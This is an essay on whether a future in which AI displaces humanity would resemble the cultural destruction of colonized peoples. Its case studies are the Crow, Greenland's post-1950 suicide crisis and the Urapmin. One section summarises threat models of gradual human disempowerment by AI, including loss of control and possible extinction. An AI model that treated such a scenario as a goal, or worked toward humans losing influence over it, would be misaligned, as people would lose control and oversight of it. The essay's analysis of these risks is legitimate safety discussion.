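# How humanity's displacement by AI would differ from colonial cultural destruction

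## What colonization destroyed, and how displacement by AI could differ

Displacement by artificial intelligence (AI) is a possible future in which AI systems take over the work, decisions and cultural production through which people have shaped their societies, whether or not people survive and prosper. Some writers compare that future with the end of colonized peoples' ways of life. Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, a people of the northern Plains who live mainly in Montana, described such an ending. In the late 1920s, near the end of his life, he told his story to a white writer, Frank B. Linderman, but would not talk about the years after the buffalo had gone and the Crow had moved onto a reservation. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts "fell to the ground", and that "after this nothing happened."

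Taken literally, the last sentence is false. Plenty Coups led his people into farming and went to Washington to defend their land. According to the Montana Historical Society, when a government delegation came for more of that land in 1898, he had a young Crow man, Carl Leider, read out an itemized list of payments the government had promised but not made. In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) therefore asked what the chief might have meant if he was saying something true.

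Lear bases his reading on "counting coups", the feats by which Crow warriors earned honor, rather than on the obvious explanation, depression. The philosopher Charles Taylor, reviewing the book in 2007 for The New York Review of Books, described the central feat, in which a warrior planted a stick in the ground in the face of the enemy and held that line or died. The act forced the other side to recognize a boundary, which a nomadic hunting people needed, and it made sense only while tribes fought one another over hunting grounds. Once that way of life had ended, a man could make the same movements, but they would not be a brave act, or even a failed attempt at one. Lear compares this to ordering in a restaurant. A customer can still order a buffalo burger after the last buffalo has died, even though the restaurant can't serve it, but in a world without restaurants nobody can order at all.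 Lear calls the end of a way of life in this sense "cultural devastation", meaning that people can no longer perform the acts and roles that gave it meaning, or can no longer make sense of them.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that Lear wavered between using "devastation" for a way of life that has become impossible and for one that has become unintelligible. In comments quoted in *Cultural devastation vs. cultural collapse* (Taggart, 2015), Dreyfus kept "devastation" for the first and called the second "collapse". Devastation is like losing the person you love. The love still makes sense, and the danger is nostalgia. Collapse is like falling out of love, when you cannot understand what you ever saw in the person and getting them back would be embarrassing.

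The Crow seem to have suffered the milder fate by Dreyfus's test, since Plenty Coups still admired the old life. Lear gave something like an answer in a talk, according to a reading group's published notes, *Spring, Week 5 Meeting* (2008). He said the Crow could remember their old concepts and understand them in theory, but could no longer use them to work out how to go on. Similarly, someone displaced by AI might miss work that still seems worth doing, or might come to find it odd that anyone ever took pride in it. The Point's *On Preservation* describes this second danger when it applies Lear to AI.

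Loss of meaning is the loss of the roles, standards and purposes by which people judged their lives worthwhile, while despair is a lasting hopelessness in individuals. Plenty Coups testified to a loss of meaning but, on Lear's reading, refused to despair. He kept hoping for a good life that he could not yet describe, which is the "radical hope" of Lear's title. But Taylor wrote that when a culture closes down and nothing counteracts the loss, the usual result is widespread demoralization, drinking and drug use, family violence and young people leaving school early. The comparison with AI depends on whether loss of meaning causes these harms by itself, and we can't tell that from the history of the Crow.

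### What else the Crow and their neighbors suffered

Too much else happened to the Crow at the same time. Smallpox epidemics in the 1840s helped reduce them from about 10,000 people in 1830 to fewer than 2,000, according to the Buffalo Bill Center of the West's *Paul Dyck Collection*. An 1851 treaty defined their land as 38 million acres, an 1868 treaty left them eight million, and the reservation today covers 2.2 million.

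The Montana Historical Society describes life on the state's early reservations. People needed a pass to leave. Government agents outlawed ceremonies such as the Sun Dance and could withhold food from families who held them or who refused to give up their children to boarding schools. Crow policemen earned six dollars for each child they delivered. Tuberculosis sickened a third of all American Indians. In the winter of 1883–84, about 600 Blackfeet, a quarter of the tribe, starved to death in northern Montana, and the Assiniboine lost some 300 people. The Society does not list the Crow, who lived on a separate reservation, among the tribes that lost people that winter. In 1923 the government hired cattlemen to shoot thousands of horses on the Crow and Northern Cheyenne reservations, where the herds ate grass that white ranchers wanted.

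Much of this was dispossession, the taking of a people's land, food supply or other means of living, and it came with contempt. Columbus Delano, the Secretary of the Interior, said in 1872 that the government had a duty to coerce Indians into adopting "our habits and customs", and the boarding schools tried to make children forget their own. Contempt here includes its effect on the people subjected to it, who may come to see themselves as inferior.

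Any of these things could cause despair even without a loss of meaning. A family story from the Northern Cheyenne, neighbors of the Crow, shows how hard it is to separate the causes. By 1914 Northern Cheyenne ranchers were known for high-quality cattle. That year the reservation agent confiscated 20,000 to 30,000 head, and within a few years mismanagement had cut the herd to 4,000. Richard Littlebear, a Northern Cheyenne educator, said that his grandfather had owned livestock, built a house and provided well for his family, but that after the seizure "all incentive seemed to desert him". His grandfather had already found a way to live after the bison were gone, and by Littlebear's account the confiscation ended it. An observer who met him in 1920 could easily have blamed his condition on the death of the old culture.

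Colonization ended particular arrangements among the Crow, the Northern Cheyenne and the other peoples in this history, but the peoples themselves are still living. The Crow tribe has about 11,000 enrolled members, some 7,900 of whom live on the reservation. In 1904 a government agent started a fair there to show off Indian farming. The Crow used it to strengthen their own traditions, and Crow Fair is now one of the most popular summer events in Montana. Even counting coups came back when Joe Medicine Crow, a Crow historian, performed all four of the war deeds required of a Crow chief while serving in the Second World War. In the University of Notre Dame interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear recalled a tribal leader telling Nina Sanders, the Crow curator of an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum, "You have counted coups today." Indigenous people also have their own part in the argument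 about AI. An essay for the Stanford Humanities Center on whether AI is a new colonizer describes their languages and cultures as exceptionally vulnerable to change and globalization.

### Displacement without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence without anything like the conquest by AI systems found in most stories of AI catastrophe. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, according to the paper, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has reason to educate them and listen to them. It also relies on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. Kulveit and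 colleagues suspect that this dependence on people protects human interests more than voting does, and that it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could end the dependence of firms and states on people, even if no AI system schemes or rebels. Pay for labor has made up around 60 percent of US output for over a century. If machines do the work better and more cheaply, workers lose most of that income and, with it, their bargaining power. Firms that insist on human decisions lose ground to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. Oil states are a partial precedent, since a government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens and responds to them less. Economic remedies can also weaken people politically. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can buy food, but the state no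 longer needs them and they rely on it for their income.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or become richer while their share of influence over society shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they can no longer meet even their basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

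One comparison for humanity's relative disempowerment in culture is the position of Indigenous peoples in North America today. Many of their cultures are in some ways more vibrant and expressive than ever. Artists combine old methods with modern tools, digital media carry traditional knowledge further, and tribes have stronger ties with one another. Yet these cultures are marginal within the states that surround them, and human culture as a whole might become similarly marginal beside a larger culture that AI systems produce. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish while losing influence. But it compares only end states and leaves out the smallpox, hunger and confiscations that made these peoples marginal, so it doesn't show whether people who reached the same position comfortably would mind.

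The harm also depends on how much of life the displacement covers. Taylor observed that if concert music disappeared, a virtuoso violinist would suffer a hard blow but could still be a spouse, earn money or be active in a church. A Crow warrior had no such separate roles to fall back on, because war shaped children's names, women's dances, prayer and what a father had to teach. Losing a job to AI resembles the violinist's loss, but Kulveit and colleagues describe something closer to the warrior's, in which machines also compete in decision-making, art and even companionship, where a displaced worker would otherwise look for purpose.

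A peaceful and prosperous displacement is only one possibility. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists a numerous, materially prosperous humanity without influence as one endpoint, alongside extinction and the collapse of civilization, and adds that dependence on AI does not have to lead there. The loss of influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic means of winning it back. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human power. This section still examines the peaceful version because it looks least like colonization, so if the comparison fails for any version, it fails for this one.

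### The differences

Writers who use colonial history to think about AI often concede that the comparison fits badly in places. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, which draws advice on facing a stronger power from the histories of the Aztecs, the Māori and Aboriginal Australians, mentions "many important disanalogies" without listing them. Disanalogies here are differences that may stop a conclusion about colonization from holding for AI. Six such differences bear on loss of meaning and despair.

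| Difference | Colonized peoples such as the Crow | Peaceful displacement by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Soldiers, police and the threat of arrest enforced the change | Nobody has to use force |
| Contempt | Officials treated the people as inferior and tried to stamp out their customs | AI systems need not despise anyone |
| Dispossession | Land, cattle and horses went to others or to slaughter | People could keep what they own and grow richer |
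| Speed and consent | The change came within a generation and mostly under duress | The change could be slower and come through people's own choices |
| An outside human culture | Another human society surrounded them | No human society would remain outside |
| Universality | One people lost its way of life while others carried on | Everyone would lose it together |

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. People would avoid dispossession only if they lost power relative to AI but kept what they already had. They may also come to see themselves as inferior without a ruler who holds them in contempt, simply by watching AI do their work better.

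Consent is the least clear-cut difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as an accumulation of local and often rational delegations. This is gradual consent, in which people accept a large change through many small choices without ever choosing the final result. But colonized peoples also made choices. Plenty Coups allied the Crow with the United States because he saw no other course that might save their country, and after the starvation of 1883–84 the northern tribes sold land because they had nothing else left to sell. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to adopt AI will lose out to those who do not. A shopkeeper who automates to avoid bankruptcy consents in roughly the same sense as a hungry tribe that sold land, though with far less at stake.

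A loss that falls on all of humanity leaves no human group outside it, which may both help and hurt. When a loss falls on one people or profession while others carry on as before, the losers have to live beside the winners and measure themselves against them. Humanity as a whole would be spared that, at least among humans. But the Crow could also draw on the society around them. Plenty Coups sent young people to its universities so that white people could not use their knowledge to oppress the Crow, and men who returned from its schools held the government to its treaties. If humanity lost its way of life everywhere, it would have no other people to learn from.

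### A wrong and a harm

Violence, contempt and dispossession were wrongs, meaning things that someone did to the Crow. A harm is a loss, whatever caused it. The shooting of the horses was both a wrong and a harm, because the tribes had refused to allow it and then lost the animals. If an epidemic had killed the same herds, the tribes would have lost just as many horses, but nobody would have wronged them.

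Lear's argument is about a harm that can happen without anyone doing wrong. If drought had killed off the bison and the Plains tribes had then chosen to make peace, nobody would have wronged the Crow, but they still could not have counted coups. Displacement by AI without violence or theft would avoid the worst of what colonizers did, but people might still lose what the Crow lost.

Displacement by AI might well do less harm than colonization if nobody killed or humiliated anyone, since grief for the dead and humiliation are harms in their own right. But a loss without a wrongdoer may be harder to bear, or at least harder to reverse. The Crow knew who owed them money, and their delegations lobbied in Washington and kept control of large territories. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could gradually lose influence without anyone planning it, and people who lost it that way might find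 nobody to hold to a promise.

### How cases can serve as tests

No people has ever lost its way of life while everything else stayed the same, as a proper experiment would require. But some peoples went through rapid change without a war, felt humiliated without being conquered, or saw their incomes rise again long after the loss. Some professions have also already encountered AI systems that outperform them. Each of these cases lacks or isolates a feature of colonization, so it gives some evidence about that feature.

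The inference is strongest when people despaired even though a feature of colonization was missing. If people who met no violence still fell into despair, then violence is not necessary for despair, and the prospect of a nonviolent displacement by AI is less reassuring than it seems. Such a case would not show that violence is harmless or that loss of meaning caused the despair, because contempt or poverty may have remained. A case in which people did not despair is harder to interpret. The missing feature may explain the difference, but so may their religion, their numbers or a generous government, and a handful of cases cannot rule out such explanations. Agreement between cases that lack different features is stronger evidence than any single case.

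The evidence also comes in several forms that measure different things. Suicide rates are the most concrete evidence of despair because they count deaths, but they miss most people in despair, who do not kill themselves. They also depend on alcohol, access to weapons and how officials record deaths. In small populations, they fluctuate widely. Smallpox left 2,000 Crow, and in a population that size a single suicide in a year would be a rate of 50 per 100,000.

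Interviews and questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms cover far more people and detect distress that does not kill, but they do not measure loss of meaning as such. According to the notes in *Spring, Week 5 Meeting*, Lear used marriage to explain why. Someone may feel that being married to a particular person no longer makes sense, or that marriage itself no longer does. Both are states of mind. But if the rulers of a future city abolished intimacy altogether, nobody there could be married, whatever they felt. On this view, a population could score well on a questionnaire after its way of life had ended, or badly while it was still intact.

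Incomes measure what people have to live on, so they can show whether people were dispossessed and whether anyone compensated them. But they don't measure relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while losing influence.

Testimony is the most direct evidence of loss of meaning, because only someone who lived by a set of standards can report that those standards no longer give any guidance. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman who also talked to Linderman, told him that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. But such reports come from few people and reach us through others. Plenty Coups was speaking some forty years after the move to the reservation, and Linderman, a white author, chose what to print. Lear, who built his interpretation on the chief's last four words, told the University of Notre Dame interviewer that he does not know what Plenty Coups meant.

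## Greenland after 1950, rapid change without war

About 90 percent of Greenland's 56,000 people are Inuit. In the decades after 1950, most Inuit there left a life of hunting and fishing in small settlements for towns with wages, hospitals and Danish officials. Denmark fought no war to bring this about. If violence caused the despair of the Crow and their neighbors, the Greenlanders should have fared much better.

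Danish rule had begun in 1721, and by colonial standards it was mild. Settlers never took over the land, nobody enslaved the Inuit, and nearly everyone still speaks Greenlandic. Bjerregaard and Larsen (2016) call it "relatively benign" in *Health Aspects of Colonization and the Post-Colonial Period in Greenland*. But smallpox arrived from Copenhagen in 1734 and killed more than 2,000 people near the first mission. Missionaries also baptized everyone on the west coast within about 70 years. Until the Second World War, however, Denmark kept Greenland closed to outsiders and restricted alcohol sales.

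### How Denmark modernized Greenland

After the war, a Danish commission known as G-50 recommended a commercial fishing industry and support for concentrating the population in fewer places. In 1953 Greenland stopped being a colony and became, at least in law, an equal part of the Danish kingdom. A huge building program followed. Inge Lynge, a Danish psychiatrist who first came to work at a sanatorium in Nuuk, the capital, around 1960, saw much of it happen. *Mental Disorders in Greenland* (Lynge, 1997) describes what people gained and lost.

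Health improved enormously. In 1953 between 6 and 7 percent of the population had active tuberculosis, and the disease caused a quarter of all deaths. Better housing and medical care steeply reduced deaths from tuberculosis and acute infections by the 1960s, and today hardly anyone in Greenland dies of them. Every town got a hospital. Fewer infants died and more were born, so children under 15 eventually made up half the population.

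People had already begun moving to the towns with the cod fishery. Denmark also encouraged this move and closed some settlements. The share of the population living in villages fell from half in 1950 to 15 percent in 2014. The towns had the schools, the shops and the jobs, though people often needed Danish to get ahead there.

Danes planned the program and did much of the work. Their share of Greenland's population rose from about 4 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 1975. The seasonal Danish laborers had to be unmarried, and they had money and alcohol. By 1976, Danes made up 59 percent of the men aged 25 to 39 in Nuuk. Lynge writes that many Greenlandic girls were drawn to the newcomers, who represented the new age, and that young Greenlandic men came under pressure.

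### The rise in suicide

The best evidence of what happened next comes from Greenland's register of causes of death. *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* combines the register with census and population records from 1970 to 2018 and counts 1,952 suicides among Inuit born and living in Greenland. The adjusted rates in the table are what the rates would be if the population had the same mix of ages throughout.

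| Period | Suicides | Rate per 100,000 people a year | Rate adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 56 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| 1985–89 | 268 | 120.5 | 99.7 |
| 1995–99 | 251 | 102.4 | 106.1 |
| 2005–09 | 211 | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| 2015–18 (four years) | 163 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

The rate quadrupled in fifteen years and has fallen slowly since. Denmark's rate in recent years was about a seventh of Greenland's. The rise from 56 deaths to 268 is too large to be chance, even in so small a population. In the 1980s Greenland had an unusually large number of young people, who were most at risk, and this raised the peak. After adjusting for age, the rate stays roughly level from the late 1980s until the early 2000s, and only then starts to fall.

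The start of the rise is harder to date. Bjerregaard and Larsen (2015), in *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit*, found records of ten suicides between 1901 and 1930, one in the early 1950s and none in the late 1950s. Lynge gives rates of 10 to 13 per 100,000 for the 1950s, although both works rely on the chief medical officer's annual reports. In both, the rate is very low early in the century and close to 20 per 100,000 in the 1960s, before the steep climb. So recorded suicide was still rare after more than two centuries of Danish rule, and long after most Inuit had given up their old religion.

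Most of those who died by suicide were young. Youth suicide began to rise among people born in the 1950s and was far higher among those born in the 1960s. Over the whole period, men aged 20 to 24 had the highest rate, 387 per 100,000 a year. Above the age of 30, suicide rates hardly differed between the generations born from 1950 to 1989. The rate among people born in the 1990s also peaked in youth, but at a lower level.

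The suicide crisis also affected women, although deaths were concentrated among young men. In health surveys, women reported serious suicidal thoughts at least as often as men did, and their suicide rate was still rising slowly in 2018, long after the men's rate had started to fall.

Suicide also rose at different times in different parts of the country. It rose early in Nuuk, to more than 150 suicides per 100,000 people a year in the 1980s, but the rate there has been around 60 since the 2000s. In the remote east, the rate kept climbing to about 300 in the late 1990s, and in 2015–18 it was still three times the national rate. Only some 3,100 people live in the east, so a rate of 300 means about nine deaths a year. Bjerregaard and Larsen think modernization may explain this order, because it reached the capital first and the east late, and living conditions in the east stayed poor, but they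 say their data do not directly support this explanation.

### Lost roles, alcohol and Danish control

Lynge comes closest to describing a loss of meaning in Lear's sense. In the old hunting communities people admired generosity, since nobody gained by keeping a full store while the neighbors starved. In a cash economy a family has to save, so generosity can look like waste and stinginess can look like thrift. Older people also lost their role. When the doctors Sara and Peder Helms worked in East Greenland in the late 1940s, grandparents looked after the children and mended tools and clothes. By 1980 the old people lived in an old people's home and the children spent their days in institutions.

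Earlier outside help had worked differently. After an influenza epidemic in 1935–36 left many children in East Greenland without a provider, a Danish-funded institution gave the boys hunting equipment and the girls sewing tools and let them stay in their own households. Sara Helms, who had run the institution, later found that they had managed as well as children who grew up with both parents, except that more of the boys who became hunters had died in kayak accidents. This is one small study by someone with a stake in the result, but it suggests that help does less harm when it leaves people with something to do for one another.

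The steep rise in deaths came among people who grew up after the old roles were lost. This is hard to explain by the loss of a role alone, which would be expected to raise deaths most among the hunters and grandparents who had held those roles. Lynge answers with the French sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of anomie, a state in which a society no longer has shared rules to guide what people strive for. On this view, the young suffered because they had no settled standards to grow into. That fits the ages of the dead, but it makes the theory harder to test, since it could explain a rise in either generation.

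Alcohol is a more concrete possible cause. Denmark lifted the restrictions on its sale at the end of 1954, and by 1960 Greenlanders drank more per person than Danes. By the early 1970s consumption had reached almost 20 liters of pure alcohol a year per person over 15. Leif Sølling, who studied alcohol imports between 1961 and 1972, found that they grew about as fast as incomes, so rising prosperity helped pay for the drinking.

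Bjerregaard and Larsen used a 2014 health survey in which 1,841 Inuit filled in a confidential questionnaire. More than 60 percent of those born between 1965 and 1995 remembered some alcohol problems in their childhood homes. Child sexual abuse was more common in these homes, and the researchers think this was often because drunken parents could not control what happened there. Among women who had been sexually abused as children, 18 percent had seriously considered suicide in the year before the survey, compared with 6 percent of other women. Among men, the figures were 24 and 9 percent.

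These strong associations would explain why the suicide rate stayed high after drinking fell in the late 1980s, because children born in the years of heaviest drinking were only then growing up. But respondents reported on their childhoods and their present troubles in the same survey, which makes cause and effect hard to separate, and 37 percent of the people approached did not take part. The link to alcohol also doesn't rule out lost roles as a cause, since a Greenlandic commission on drinking concluded in 1971 that the upheaval in society had led to the heavy drinking.

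In *Cultural change and mental health in Greenland*, Bjerregaard and Curtis (2002) argued that rapid development could not be harmful in itself, because some groups had done well out of it. They used two surveys from the 1990s that screened Inuit in Greenland and Inuit who had moved to Denmark for psychiatric problems, using a standard questionnaire. In Greenland, people who spoke Danish, alone or alongside Greenlandic, were less likely to have such problems, probably because they had better jobs and incomes. But suicidal thoughts were common in the capital and among migrants who had grown up in Denmark, two groups that had adopted much of the new way of life.

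Bjerregaard and Lynge reviewed the evidence up to 1999 and could not single out any component of modernization as the main cause of the suicides. Nine years after that overview, Bjerregaard and Larsen still thought it reasonable to see the social change and the suicides as causally related, but wrote that little was known about how one led to the other. They also noted that the suicide rate did not keep rising after 1980, even though towns kept growing and travel and communication kept improving. The speed of change may still matter, and the Plains peoples offer a better test of this because some of them lost the bison faster than others.

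Danish control is the remaining explanation. Greenland gained home rule in 1979, but the suicide rate over the next five years was twice that of the previous five. Danish control could still be a cause, because the young people who died in the early 1980s had grown up under it, and Danes kept running the health service until 1992. Control also affected how Greenlanders saw themselves. In 1949, before most of the building had started, Ehrström studied 1,073 people in one northern district and found that contact with Europeans had created a sense of inferiority, especially in Greenlanders who lived close to them. Bjerregaard and Larsen admit that no health study in Greenland has measured discrimination. Discrimination could therefore have caused some of the despair without appearing in any of these figures. The effects of contempt are clearer among the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, who felt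 humiliated without having been conquered.

### Coercion without an army

Greenland's modernization was less peaceful than the argument so far assumes. No soldiers enforced it, but Greenlanders did not deal with the Danes on equal terms, and some of what Danish officials did was violent in a broader sense.

Incomes show the inequality most clearly. In 2013, working-age people born in Greenland earned an average of 151,000 kroner, while those born elsewhere, mostly Danes, earned 277,000. The gap reflects differences in schooling and language as well as unequal treatment. Greenlanders who were far better off than their grandparents still lived beside people who earned, on average, nearly twice as much.

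Denmark also took children from their families. Fortune (2025) describes how the authorities removed young Inuit children and gave them to Danish foster families for re-education, and how they forcibly separated other families on the basis of parental competence tests. Bjerregaard and Larsen write that Denmark never forced Greenlandic children into boarding schools abroad, although it enticed parents to send them to school in Denmark for a year. That may be accurate about schools, but it leaves out these separations.

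The gravest case is contraception. From the mid-1960s, doctors in the Danish-run health service fitted thousands of Greenlandic women and girls with intrauterine devices (IUDs), which prevent pregnancy for years. Naja Lyberth, now a trauma therapist, told JusticeInfo that she was 14 and not yet sexually active when the school doctor sent all the girls in her class to the hospital to get one. Denmark puts the total at more than 4,000 by the mid-1970s, reportedly half of the fertile women in Greenland. Some of them wanted an IUD, but nobody can say how many because doctors did not have to record consent.

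In 2022 the Danish and Greenlandic governments agreed on an independent inquiry into contraception practices in Greenland from 1960 to 1991. For *Uvildig udredning af antikonceptionspraksis i Kalaallit Nunaat i perioden 1960-1991*, Jensen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) collected women's accounts and searched the medical archives. The 354 women who came forward reported 488 instances, according to The Independent. Until October 1973 the law required a parent's consent for any girl under 18. Women described 54 cases in Greenland up to 1972 involving girls under 18, and they remembered that they or their parents had agreed in only eight of them. The chief medical officer had demanded written consent from parents, but the researchers found no such document. They could not tell whether someone had thrown the forms away or nobody had ever asked for them.

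The campaign was part of the modernization. Better health care had made the population grow quickly, and each additional child added to the cost of the promised housing and schools. A. C. Normann, the Danish minister for Greenland, told parliament in 1970 that this growth had forced the government to do more to improve living conditions, and that IUDs had helped lower the birth rate. Doctors and officials could believe they were helping Greenlanders while making one of the most personal decisions for them.

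Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologized in August 2025 for the forced contraception of Greenlandic women, and did so again in person a month later (Reuters, *Denmark's PM apologises in person to Greenland women over forced contraception*, 2025). In August 2026 Denmark approved payments of 300,000 kroner, about $46,500, to each victim. Qarsoq Høegh-Dam, one of Greenland's two members of the Danish parliament, told Baker that women had died while waiting for the money (*Denmark passes compensation bill for thousands of Inuit in Greenland*, 2026).

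Another inquiry examined whether the campaign was genocide, but it broke up before finishing. According to AP's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls constituted genocide* (2026), two of its four members left and wrote their own report. They found no evidence that anyone had meant to destroy the Greenlandic population and concluded that there had been no genocide. The other report, the only one Greenland's government accepted, left the question open and called for a study of how Denmark had treated children and families in the same period. According to Cyprus Mail's *Forced birth control in Greenland violated women's rights but didn't constitute genocide* (2026), both reports found that giving contraception without valid consent had violated the women's right to a private life.

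The campaign can hardly explain the suicides by itself, since it targeted women and girls and the steepest rise was among young men. It may well have added to them. Naaja Nathanielsen, Greenland's other member of the Danish parliament, spoke of "tremendous trauma" that still affects later generations. Whether or not it added to the suicides, the campaign was a form of violence, even though Greenland changed without war.

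### What a case without war can show

Suicide quadrupled in Greenland without a war, while incomes rose and far fewer people died of tuberculosis. This weakens a common reassurance that people displaced by AI would cope as long as nobody attacked them and everyone had enough. Bjerregaard and Larsen make a similar point about colonial history, writing that subtle stresses can damage mental health, just as genocide or the loss of a language can.

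We can't tell from Greenland's history, or from that of the Crow, whether lost meaning would have been enough without the other causes. In Greenland, alcohol, child abuse, unequal incomes and coercion by doctors all arrived within the same twenty years as the end of the hunting life.

The fall in Nuuk's suicide rate is the most hopeful part of the record, but displacement by AI may not be followed by a similar recovery. The capital changed earlier than anywhere else in Greenland, and its rate later dropped by more than half, though it is still several times Denmark's. Some of the drop may be because people who were doing well moved there. But Nuuk also has the most jobs, the best schools and the widest choice of things to do, and the surveys of the 1990s found fewer psychiatric problems among people who had found a place in the new society. The Greenlanders who recovered seem to have done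 so partly by taking up new roles. An economy run by AI could give people Nuuk's wealth but offer them few such roles.

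## The Urapmin of Papua New Guinea, humiliation without conquest

The Urapmin are about 400 people who garden and hunt in the mountains of Papua New Guinea, six hours' hard walk from their nearest neighbors. They have no road, airstrip or electricity and rarely handle money. In 1977, within about a year, the whole community became Christian and gave up the religion that had governed their gardens, their houses and the way boys became men. No army or missionary forced them to convert, and they kept their land.

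Few outsiders ever came to the Urapmin, yet the anthropologist Joel Robbins, in *Becoming Sinners* (2004), traced the end of their old way of life to a feeling of humiliation. Their history is therefore a better test of how contempt affects a culture than Greenland's, where discrimination arrived along with many other changes.

Australia began to govern the area only in the late 1940s. Robbins's chapter in *The Demise of Religion* describes a minimal colonial government that mostly treated the Urapmin as an afterthought. But in the 1950s it appointed an Urapmin man to enforce its few rules, including a ban on cannibalism, and he jailed people who disobeyed. One purpose of the old rituals was to turn boys into strong warriors, and warfare in the region had ended by the 1960s. When fighting stopped, the Urapmin lost some of what the Crow had lost, but that doesn't explain why the Urapmin gave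 up the rest themselves.

### How Robbins explains the conversion

Robbins took the idea of humiliation from the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who wrote in 1992 about how Pacific peoples dealt with Western goods. At first, according to Sahlins, they used these goods to do more of what they already valued, usually for about a hundred years and in some places for two or three hundred. They wanted development in the Western sense only after they had learned to hate what they had and to hold "their own existence in contempt". The reasoning is that people normally judge foreign things by their own standards, so a foreign way of life can't replace those standards until people stop trusting them.

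The Urapmin compared themselves with their neighbors long before they met Europeans. The peoples of the region shared a religion in which the Urapmin held exalted roles as ritual specialists. In the 1950s Australian Baptist missionaries settled among the peoples to the east and west. Those neighbors began to convert in the 1960s, which left the Urapmin as experts in a religion that others were leaving. According to *Conviction of Sin, Hope for Redemption*, Brian Howell's review of the book, Robbins argues that this change caused "cultural humiliation" and that Urapmin leaders tried to regain their position.

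The Urapmin began by sending many of their young people, mostly boys, to the mission school. The students did so well that the mission hired some of them as evangelists to even more remote groups. Others went home and taught their relatives to read the Bible, but made few converts. Until the mid-1970s, they knew a good deal about Christianity but hardly practiced it.

In 1977 local people brought the Urapmin a Christian revival that had begun in New Zealand. Villagers said that the Holy Spirit "kicked" them. They felt hot and became convinced that they were sinners and that God existed. They moved the most important ancestral bones into the forest and burned magical objects. Men left the men's houses and moved in with the women and children. The Urapmin also abandoned most of the old taboos, which had kept men and women from eating the same foods or walking on the same paths. The Urapmin,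 perhaps women most of all, therefore gained some freedom by giving up their religion.

Humiliation explains parts of the Urapmin's conversion that other causes don't. Howell notes that Christianity promised them no material benefit, and that Robbins uses a detailed history to argue that social disruption was not the main cause. But colonization had upset the ranking of peoples around the Urapmin, even though it barely touched their own villages. They also converted only about thirty years after colonial rule began, much sooner than Sahlins's timetable would suggest.

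It is harder to show that the humiliation came first. Robbins began his fieldwork in 1991, about fourteen years after the revival, and people told him that God "came and got us". Howell reports that many Urapmin expect to become white when Jesus returns, which does suggest a sense of inferiority. But Robbins recorded this belief among people who were already Christians, so they may have learned from the new religion to look down on themselves.

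### Life under the new standard

Lear's book on the Crow led Robbins to ask how a religion stops working. He answered with the philosopher John Searle's idea that social facts depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Printed paper counts as money where people accept it as such. Similarly, going through the initiation rituals used to count as becoming a man among the Urapmin.

After the initiations had ended, one young man tried to initiate himself. His father had died early, and he drifted in and out of the community. Older boys had once worn large wigs in one of the initiations, so he sat on his family's verandah for several days in a Rastafarian dreadlock wig and announced that he was initiating himself. People were puzzled and took little interest, and he left again. Like a Crow who planted a stick in the ground after the wars had ended, he could copy part of the old act,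 but doing so no longer made him an initiated man.

A few old rites survive in a Christian form. When prayer fails to cure a sick child, the Urapmin sometimes sacrifice a pig to the spirit they believe is holding the child. In one such rite, the pastor told God that the pig was "just meat" and asked God to do the healing.

The Urapmin seldom mentioned their old religion unless Robbins pressed them. They now say that Afek, the ancestor who according to that religion created them, was an ordinary person who misled people about her powers. In Dreyfus's terms this is closer to collapse than to devastation, because the Urapmin no longer loved their old religion and did not miss it.

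They were uneasy, though. *Between Reproduction and Freedom* (Robbins, 2007) describes people who constantly examined their consciences because Jesus might return at any moment. They regarded anger, shame and strong desire as sins in themselves, so a person could sin by coveting a neighbor's crops on the way to a garden or by scolding a child. People went to church at least three times a week and confessed to a pastor or deacon. Then they joined a "Spirit disko", a dance in which the Holy Spirit shook them violently until it had thrown out their sins and they collapsed on the church floor, after which their struggle against sin began again.

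Many Christians elsewhere hold similar beliefs without worrying so much. Robbins thinks the Urapmin worry because they changed their religion but not the way they make a living. To start a shared garden or a new friendship, someone has to push other people a little. The old morality allowed this if the person also honored existing obligations, but the new one forbids imposing one's will on others at all. The Urapmin therefore often sin by doing what ordinary life requires. In Robbins's account, humiliation helped bring in the new morality, but the torment comes from trying to follow it while living in the old way.

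The Urapmin were tormented but not in despair, because they had a ritual that freed them from sin for a while, and they hoped for heaven. Robbins relied on what he saw and heard, not on counts of suicides or psychiatric symptoms, and a suicide rate would mean little in a group of 400 people. The case is good evidence that people can dismantle their own way of life without anyone forcing them. It is much weaker evidence about what humiliation does to people who find nothing to replace what they gave up, because the Urapmin found a new faith within the same year.

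### Mosko's objection

Mark Mosko, an anthropologist who has studied another people of Papua New Guinea, the North Mekeo, thinks Robbins exaggerates the break with the past. Many anthropologists hold that people in this part of the Pacific see a person as made up of parts that come from others and can be given away, for example as gifts. In *Partible penitents* (2010), Mosko argued that Christians think of persons in much the same way, because believers and God also exchange parts of themselves. He thinks this similarity explains why conversion was so fast. In *Unbecoming individuals* (2015), he extended the argument to the early church and to Luther and Calvin, and rejected Robbins's description of Christianity as "unrelentingly individualistic".

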